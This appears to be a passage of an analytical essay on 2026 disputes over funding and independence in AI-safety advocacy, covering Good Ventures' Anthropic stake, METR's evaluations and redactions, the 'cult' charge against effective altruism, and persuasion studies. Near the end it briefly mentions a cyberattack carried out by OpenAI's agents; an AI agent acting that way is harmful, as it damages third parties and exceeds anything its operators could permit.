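Adelstein answered the point about donors by saying that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". He is right, since rejecting the warnings on that ground would be the genetic fallacy, and a case that AI is safe has to rest on arguments about AI itself.

This reply works best when readers can check the reasoning themselves. If a Redwood paper describes an experiment that other researchers can repeat, the size of Redwood's grant doesn't affect whether the result holds. But most people can't rerun the experiment or follow the dispute about it, so they rely on somebody's judgement, and it matters whether that person would have reached the same conclusion whatever the evidence. An organisation that would raise the alarm in any case gives its readers no information by raising it, even if the danger is real.

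Funding can make expert agreement weaker evidence without corrupting anyone. If a donor who fears AI funds young researchers who fear it too, many of the full-time specialists ten years later will be people who started out worried. They are all sincere, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people no donor selected. Surveys that invite everyone who has published at the leading AI conferences, like the one Scott Alexander relied on against the capture charge, are therefore better evidence than any number of open letters from grantees.

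In his letter, Berger warned against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". He was worried about bad grantmaking, but treating grantees this way would also make their testimony less reliable.

### Did the money change public opinion?

Sacks's evidence was a poll that found 83 per cent of people in China optimistic about AI, against 39 per cent in America. The commentator Bass (2026), one of Anthropic's fiercest critics, wrote that optimism is so high in China because "China is keeping messaging tight." If he is right, the gap reflects control of information in China more than grants in America.

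Survey results from other countries make Sacks's explanation harder to believe. His percentages match those in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, where only 40 per cent of Canadians and 36 per cent of Dutch respondents saw more benefit than harm in AI. If American grants caused the pessimism, Sacks would need to explain why the Dutch were more pessimistic than Americans. American optimism in the index was also four points higher than in 2022, even though the donors were spending heavily in those years.

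Adelstein instead told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". He said they worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs rather than extinction, but he gave no figures. If he is right, a campaign about extinction is unlikely to have caused the public mood, since workers have their own reasons to fear for their jobs.

His reply weakens an argument his own side uses. Advocates who want a treaty or a slowdown like to cite polls showing that the public distrusts AI, but they can't claim that distrust as support for their views on extinction if it comes from somewhere else. His reply also doesn't rule out an effect on a smaller audience. A few million dollars spent on training congressional staff or AI reporters could change policy without changing national poll results.

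### The Anthropic shares

Two days after Amodei's September essay, Bass posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He wrote that Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic stock into Good Ventures, the foundation he runs with his wife, Cari Tuna. Bass said the stock was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later, and made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He argued that METR and other groups with the same funders could not afford to let Anthropic fail, and said METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

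The sums are plausible, but the foundation's tax filings do not confirm them. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists total assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024, the latest year it shows. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, so those accounts are too old to show where it went. Multiplying $500 million by the growth in Anthropic's valuation, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, gives roughly the $7.7 billion figure. This overstates the value of an old stake, because a company that raises money issues new shares to other investors. Even if Good Ventures holds $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, and its other assets have not changed since 2024, the shares would be about half of its portfolio, not clearly most of it. The foundation's return for the year to June 2025 should show whether it received them.

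The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, could have settled the question but declined to name the nonprofit. He said they had transferred the stock so that they would not personally profit from selling it, according to a New York Times article excerpted by Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Moskovitz, who had been a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board, told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing". On the day the shares were listed, he said Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down, which an investor who only wanted the shares to rise would not say.

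Giving up the profit answers the charge of greed but leaves a second conflict, because a foundation that holds the shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Coefficient's conflict-of-interest policy does not cover this, since it defines a conflict as one between a person's private interests and their work. A grantmaker who gains nothing privately and wants only to prevent catastrophe still has a reason to hope that Anthropic's share price holds up, because the shares fund next year's grants.

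A foundation's stake in an AI company is likelier to put pressure on research through the choice of grantees than through any one researcher's fear for their budget. Suppose a foundation holds $12 billion of Anthropic stock and gives away a tenth of its value each year. A damaging report that takes 1 per cent off the share price would cut the foundation's annual giving by $12 million. A nonprofit that receives 2 per cent of the grants would lose $240,000 out of $24 million, and few researchers would bury a finding to avoid that loss. The foundation, however, would lose $120 million in assets, and it decides whose grant to renew.

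Bass's larger theory describes a loop in which a rising share price funds louder warnings, which help Anthropic win the regulation it wants. This theory has the same conflict of motives as Parker Thayer's story of a PR operation. Bass feared that the warnings would slow American AI until China won, but that outcome would probably sink the shares that fund them.

Berger answered the general suspicion in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said, adding that Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. The organisations are still hard to separate. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and Tuna chairs Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS, the university's philanthropy research centre. Smith also described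 Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and as one of two likely main channels for new AI fortunes.

Those fortunes make the conflict larger. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, or $112 billion at the listing price. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion in its history. TNW concluded that independent scrutiny of AI was "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", so a crash in AI shares would also cut the budget for examining AI companies.

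Berger argues that governments move slowly and struggle to keep technical staff, and that companies should not regulate themselves. This is a good case for philanthropists to pay evaluators, but they can do this without holding shares in the companies being evaluated. A foundation that holds such shares could end the conflict of interest by selling them once it is free to do so.

Coefficient has accepted the principle for its own investments. In October 2026 it promised to give a malaria charity any equity it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) gives the purpose as keeping Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent". The promise covers future equity, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake more than a year earlier. If a financial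 interest in a small AI company would make policy work less credible, a stake worth billions in one of the largest should trouble Coefficient more.

### METR and the limits of disclosure

Amodei had named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside every frontier company. Four days later, the blogger SE Gyges answered "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), arguing that METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it gave METR.

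The evidence for the first objection came from METR's own report, which disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praised METR's candour but thought METR had understated the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thought METR probably would too under accountants' rules.

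METR has a partial answer on money. It says its practice has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. That makes Bass's remark about the payroll wrong if taken literally, and leaves only his claim of an indirect link through shared donors. But refusing fees doesn't address friendships between evaluators and company staff, which may matter more in a field where an evaluator's next job could be at an AI company.

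The objection about authority seems the most serious. American banks pay fees that support their federal supervisors, yet supervisors can act against a bank because it can't refuse to pay or ask them to leave. An evaluator who takes no money from Anthropic but needs its permission to enter the building is in a weaker position. Dave Karpf had made a similar point about the penalties behind bank supervision. A law that guaranteed evaluators' access would help more than more disclosures would.

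METR faced its first big test in November 2026, when it reported how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for slower progress, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) presented it that way.

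So METR will publish things that embarrass Anthropic. But this was a fairly easy test of METR's independence, because the result supports Amodei's argument that AI has begun to speed up AI research, and investors about to buy the shares would not mind learning that the products were improving faster. A finding that Anthropic had broken a safety commitment would be a much harder test.

Anthropic also had parts of the report redacted. When the House of Commons committee on business and science asked why, Pip White, who runs Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied by letter that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused to give MPs the full text but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

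Her reason is fair, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would defeat the purpose of studying the danger. But the redactions weaken the best reply to critics of METR's funding and friendships, which is that people should judge the evidence instead of the source. Readers can't do that where Anthropic has removed the evidence. They have to trust METR, so it becomes reasonable to ask about its ties. Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting an official body with no stake in the company, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, read the full text and say whether it supports the published conclusions.

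### Journalists and subpoenas

Critics have made a similar complaint about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, September 2026) reported that some of the organisations warning about AI are backed by Anthropic's allies. Bass listed The Verge, Science and TIME among the outlets that had carried Tarbell-supported work. Tarbell answers that its funders have no say over what its journalists write and that editors at the host newsrooms stay in charge.

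If editors stay in charge, donors can't dictate an article, but they can still affect how many reporters cover AI and which applicants get a start. A newsroom with a free AI reporter will run more stories about AI. Readers should be able to see the grant disclosed beside the article. Anyone who suspects a slant could compare the fellows' stories with those by other reporters on the same desk.

In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed documents about the funding of several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, a small group that had supported California's SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the criticism. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, replied that Musk had not funded the group and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its opponents.

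OpenAI had a legitimate interest in Musk's role, since he was suing the company and owned a competitor. But by Calvin's account, it also demanded Encode's private communications about SB 53, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI could have learned about Musk's role from a list of donors, without those communications.

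## Answers to the cult charge, and evidence on which replies persuade

Marc Andreessen based his cult accusation on a Wikipedia definition, but critics who revived it in September 2026 had more to base it on. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) described a twenty-five-year-old internet subculture whose members believe they think more clearly than other people. Its alumni now work at the AI companies, the institutes that study AI safety, and the philanthropies that fund the research. If a company builds something dangerous, the people who are supposed to notice may share the builders' friends, funders and expectations about the end of the world.

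### A community that expects the worst

Duncan describes the rationalist community's winter solstice ceremony in December 2025, which nearly five hundred people attended in a Berkeley music hall. Some of them worked for organisations that build AI or try to contain it. There was a choir, and the chandeliers went dark one by one. At the darkest point the organiser, who has called himself a sort of "village priest", told the room he didn't think they were going to make it.

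The resemblance to a religion is deliberate, but it is weak evidence of how the people in the hall came to their belief. People who had concluded from good evidence that they might die soon would also want company. The ceremony is better evidence of how hard it would be to stop believing. A member who decided that the danger was exaggerated could lose friends, a yearly festival and perhaps a job, so agreement inside the community is weaker evidence than agreement among people who would lose nothing by disagreeing.

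Critics also point to abuses. Duncan lists psychological workshops that former participants call coercive, and a splinter sect whose members "have been linked to six deaths". The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* cites a 2023 TIME report of sexual harassment and abuse in one of the movement's group houses. None of this is evidence about whether AI is dangerous, and a sect that broke away is poor evidence about the people it left. These reports are more relevant to oversight, because if a community is slow to act on complaints against its own members, outsiders have reason to doubt that it will be strict with a company where those members' friends work.

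Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, looked into Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had started the autumn's argument. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) wrote that Coxon had been a fellow at a London "college of political technology" in 2021. The next year, Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, according to the Capital Research Center's reading of tax filings, though Goertzel called the exact figure "online gossip". Coxon then took jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours had long advised people like him to do.

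Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, but argues that Coxon was already worried when he joined the industry, so his case can't show that the industry's secrets are what frighten people. This is a good point if Goertzel has the biography right. But the biography is not evidence that anyone planned Coxon's resignation. Goertzel infers that from the timing and from the people Coxon associated with.

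AI safety advocates certainly do some planning. Wang (2026) alleged in *INVESTIGATION*, published in the student-run Stanford Review, that effective altruists had made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. Months earlier, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had described a Bay Area gathering on how to spread the message that AI could wipe out humankind, with a former Anthropic security engineer on the panel. Campaigners for any cause hold such meetings, and this one was open enough for a newspaper to describe it.

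The cult charge also comes from people who think the movement is too kind to AI companies. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and regards Anthropic as basically part of it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants "humanists" to take over the fight against superintelligence. Goertzel sees the movement's members as infiltrators who want to slow the industry down, while Torres and Williams think they are too friendly to it. The three agree only that the movement and the companies are entangled, which is the part of the charge that outsiders can check.

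### What advocates reply

Matthew Adelstein, who defended the field against Sacks and Weiss-Blatt, answered the cult charge with a joke about a cult devoted to saving lives. Singer's *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026) and Olvera's *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) make the point seriously. Both cite an estimate of about 340,000 lives saved, mostly those of young children in poor countries, through charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends.

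A group can save children and still be wrong about AI. The figure is relevant only because it suggests that members follow evidence when they have it. Researchers can test within a few years whether bed nets prevent malaria, but they can't test claims about human extinction with a trial. People who learn well from results may be much worse at judging AI risk without them.

The economist Bryan Caplan has made roughly this criticism. He likes effective altruists but calls them "prone to groupthink and paranoia", like other humans, in a passage quoted by Veit (2026) in *Bryan Caplan vs Effective Altruism*. He also regrets that many have left cheap, proven charities for AI. "Groupthink" is a more plausible accusation than "cult" because it doesn't require a leader or coercion. Veit replied by asking for arguments and evidence instead of appeals to common sense. That is a fair demand, but it has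 to apply to both sides, and a forecast about machines that don't exist yet rests partly on judgement, which groupthink would distort.

Olvera also replies that many effective altruists, even some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone. This is a better answer than the tally of lives, because a cult would be unlikely to tolerate that much disagreement about its central doctrine. The drawback is that every insider who doubts the extinction forecast is one fewer expert whom advocates can cite in support of it.

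Advocates have also tried conceding faults. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, Scott Alexander joked that critics remembered effective altruism only for endorsing Sam Bankman-Fried and bungling a coup at OpenAI. He then listed the movement's achievements and admitted to "slightly conflating" it with rationalism and AI doomerism. This is a bigger problem than he let on, because AI safety advocates can take credit for the movement's bed nets only by counting themselves part of it, which also ties them to Bankman-Fried's fraud.

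A concession is more useful when it comes with a remedy. When METR disclosed its staff's social ties to AI companies, critics used the disclosure against it. That would have been harder if METR had also said which staff would step aside from which evaluations.

A third approach is to point to people outside the community. Besides the survey of AI researchers, advocates can cite a July 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement was lower among Harvard undergraduates, at about 40 per cent of 273 in 2024, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Voters can easily agree with such a statement when they don't have to give anything up.

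Political allies are even weaker evidence against the cult charge. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes Republicans who opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. One of them, Marjorie Taylor Greene, objected that it violated states' rights, so she sided with the advocates without using their reasoning. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* urges the movement to build a broad coalition of such people, many of whom are angrier about unaccountable billionaires than about superintelligence. That may well be good politics, but it can't rebut the charge. Only outsiders who have studied the extinction argument and accepted it can do that, which is why advocates cite Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio so often.

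### What would settle it

The cult charge is hard to answer by argument because a determined critic can treat any answer as further evidence of a cult. Such a critic can read a fluent defence as indoctrination, giving up equity as devotion, a quarrel among advocates as a schism, and an outsider's agreement as a conversion.

Advocates would do better with checks that work regardless of who is a member. A conflict-of-interest rule could bar evaluators from assessing a company that employs their partner, housemate or close friend, or where they recently applied for a job. This would address much of Duncan's complaint. Replication would address another part, especially if the people repeating a safety nonprofit's experiment think the danger is exaggerated.

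Neither check can test the forecast of extinction itself. But people who make such forecasts could write down what they expect to see in the next two years and which results would lower their estimate of the risk. Andreessen asked for roughly this in 2023.

### Accusing the accusers

Tyler Johnston investigated the critics instead. With the help of AI tools, he searched X for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts, and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash of September 2026. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law could replace regulation. Each became much more common right after Coxon resigned.

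Johnston traced much of the posting to accounts tied to the White House, a16z, the *All-In* podcast and political groups including Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. He noted that a16z funds some of this political advocacy, and concluded that the accusation of a bought campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

Johnston's data don't fully support his conclusions. A keyword search misses people who make the same criticism in other words. He also chose the accounts because they were promoting the story, so he can't say what share of all criticism came from people with ties to the industry. He inferred coordination from timing and affiliation, but Coxon's thread had 173 million views, and opponents of regulation would have responded to it at the same time without being told to. Parker Thayer made the same mistake about the other side when he theorized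 that there was a PR operation. Johnston did report heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, and by a few on the left who regard safety fears as hype. He is himself a campaigner at the Midas Project, an industry watchdog.

Evidence of payment is more useful than evidence of timing. The newsletter Obsolete reports that marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the message of Build American AI, a sister organisation of Leading the Future. A staffer at one agency said the aim was to shift public debate subtly. But these videos were about the threat from China, so the deals don't show that anyone was paid to call safety advocates a cult.

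Both sides also spend money on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but cannot give money to candidates. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million from backers including a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Obsolete reports that it has spent millions against candidates who tried to regulate AI. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards. The $100 million and $20 million are opening sums, not totals for the November elections. It is hard to describe either camp as free of corporate money. It is also misleading to treat "the AI companies" as a single interest, since OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposite sides.

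### Experiments on persuasion

A counter-accusation may persuade people even if it is unfair. The closest experimental evidence comes from medicine and energy. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) showed 439 American students 12 scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. The claims were invented or obscure, so that students would not already have firm opinions about them. Six claims appeared without an attack, and the other six each came with a different kind of attack. One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some students read that the study had no control group, and others read that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for over eight years. They then rated the claim on a six-point scale. Barnes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 199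 adults from across the United States.

The table gives the average fall in support on that scale and Cohen's *d*, which is the fall divided by the spread of the scores. Researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Attack | Students: fall (*d*) | Adults: fall (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the study | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| Conflict of interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
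| Fabricated data in this research | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| Fabricated data in earlier research | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| Reputation for sloppy work | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |
| Degree from a weak university | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |

The effects of the first four attacks did not differ reliably. Learning who paid the scientist lowered readers' ratings of a claim about as much as learning that the study was flawed. Attacks on competence had no reliable effect.

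If the experiment's results carry over to AI, which nobody has shown, the charge about funding should hurt advocates more than the charge that they are bad at forecasting. Critics might also gain little by combining charges, because an accusation of fraud combined with an attack on the data did no more damage than the attack on the data alone. The cult charge has no exact counterpart in the experiment. Like a conflict-of-interest charge, it casts doubt on people's independence, but it also casts doubt on their ability to reason, and attacks on ability had little effect.

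The comparison has other weaknesses. Many people already have opinions about AI. The scientists in the experiment never got to answer, so Barnes and colleagues measured the effect of an attack but not how much of the damage a reply can repair. They also didn't test a scientist who discloses a conflict of interest before anyone else raises it, which is the case that matters most for METR and Coefficient Giving.

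Earlier studies that they review had similar findings on funding. In one, Americans had more confidence in a new drug's safety when a university, rather than a drug company, had paid for the research. In another, scientists cared much more about method than about the source of the money. Advocates who answer an attack on their funders by citing the quality of their experiments may therefore satisfy researchers but not the public, who make up most of their audience.

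Research on replies comes mainly from work on vaccination. In a 2019 article in Nature Human Behaviour, Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch compared two ways to answer someone who denies established science. Topic rebuttals supply the facts, while technique rebuttals expose the misleading technique in the argument. *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* gives the example of a speaker who insists that vaccines should be 100 per cent safe. A topic rebuttal cites the vaccines' safety record, and a technique rebuttal points out that no medical product could meet that standard.

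Schmid and Betsch ran six experiments with 1,773 participants. Both kinds of rebuttal reduced the damage that the denier did to the audience's attitudes, and they found no evidence that combining the two worked better than either alone. With Marius Schwarzer, they reused the set-up in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (2020). Participants read about a fictitious disease and its vaccine, then watched a mock television debate. The later experiments deliberately left out committed deniers, who are much less willing to change their minds. An AI safety advocate who answers Sacks in public should probably aim to persuade the people listening rather than Sacks himself.

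An AI safety advocate could use either a topic rebuttal, such as "METR takes no fees from AI companies for its evaluations", or a technique rebuttal, such as "you are judging a claim by who paid for it". But vaccine advocates have an established body of evidence behind them, while experts on AI disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. An AI safety advocate who treats every sceptic as a science denier therefore assumes what is in dispute.

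Little and Sulik (2025) tested ridicule more directly, though on the subject of evolution. *How do you argue with a science denial meme?* studied replies on X to the question "why are there still monkeys?" Some replies explained what was wrong with the reasoning, while others mocked it with an analogy of the same form. American participants, both those who accepted evolution and those who denied it, rated the plain explanations as clearer and more persuasive. Adelstein's joke is closer to the mocking replies. Its weakness is that a listener who doesn't already know about the bed nets learns nothing from it. Its sharpness is probably not the problem, since *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* reports that a hostile tone makes little difference.

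Two experiments from 2026 concern AI, though neither tests a reply to an accusation. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after they read about AI. Most participants read neutral articles that either did or did not describe AI in human terms, and the wording made little or no difference to their views. Another 97 read articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to nuclear weapons, and their views changed substantially. So a warning can change people's views within an hour, but nobody argued against the warning in this study, and Hou and colleagues surveyed these readers immediately afterward.

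The other test took place at Harvard in March 2026, when Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then had a longer conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered questions both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Among the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, the average estimate rose by 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

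The event is mildly encouraging for advocates who would rather answer objections openly than attack the objectors. But people who choose to attend a talk with that title are not typical, there was no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. Listeners may also have felt some pressure to agree with him.

### Polls and politics since September

Public attention to AI rose quickly after Coxon's resignation. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling in which AI's importance to the public grew more in one week than in the previous year. But the polling measures only how much people care about AI, and they could start caring because they believe the warnings or because they think the warnings are a scam. Singer cites an Economist poll in which effective altruism has majority support among people familiar with its ideas. But those people are a minority, and they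 may have looked into the movement because they were already sympathetic.

Many lawmakers called for regulation, but Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", and the White House reposted a Pentagon account's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism". By November the White House had nevertheless produced an accord on superintelligence with steps that resembled some of Dario Amodei's. Either side could claim that its arguments had worked, since advocates could point to the accord and critics to the slogan.

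Neither could prove it, because too much happened at once. In the same few weeks the public heard about a resignation, a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, Amodei's call for a slower pace, and the accusations and replies that followed. Everyone who followed the news heard much the same things, so there is no group that heard only the cult charge or only Singer's answer.

Researchers could separate them with an experiment that shows everyone the same accusation, then randomly assigns people to read a joke, a concession, a list of outside experts, a request to judge the argument on its merits, or nothing. They would ask people about their trust in the speaker and the danger from AI, and ask again a month later. Detecting a small difference between two groups (*d* = 0.2) takes about 390 people in each under the usual statistical conventions. Five groups would need nearly 2,000 people, plus extra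 to cover dropouts before the second survey.
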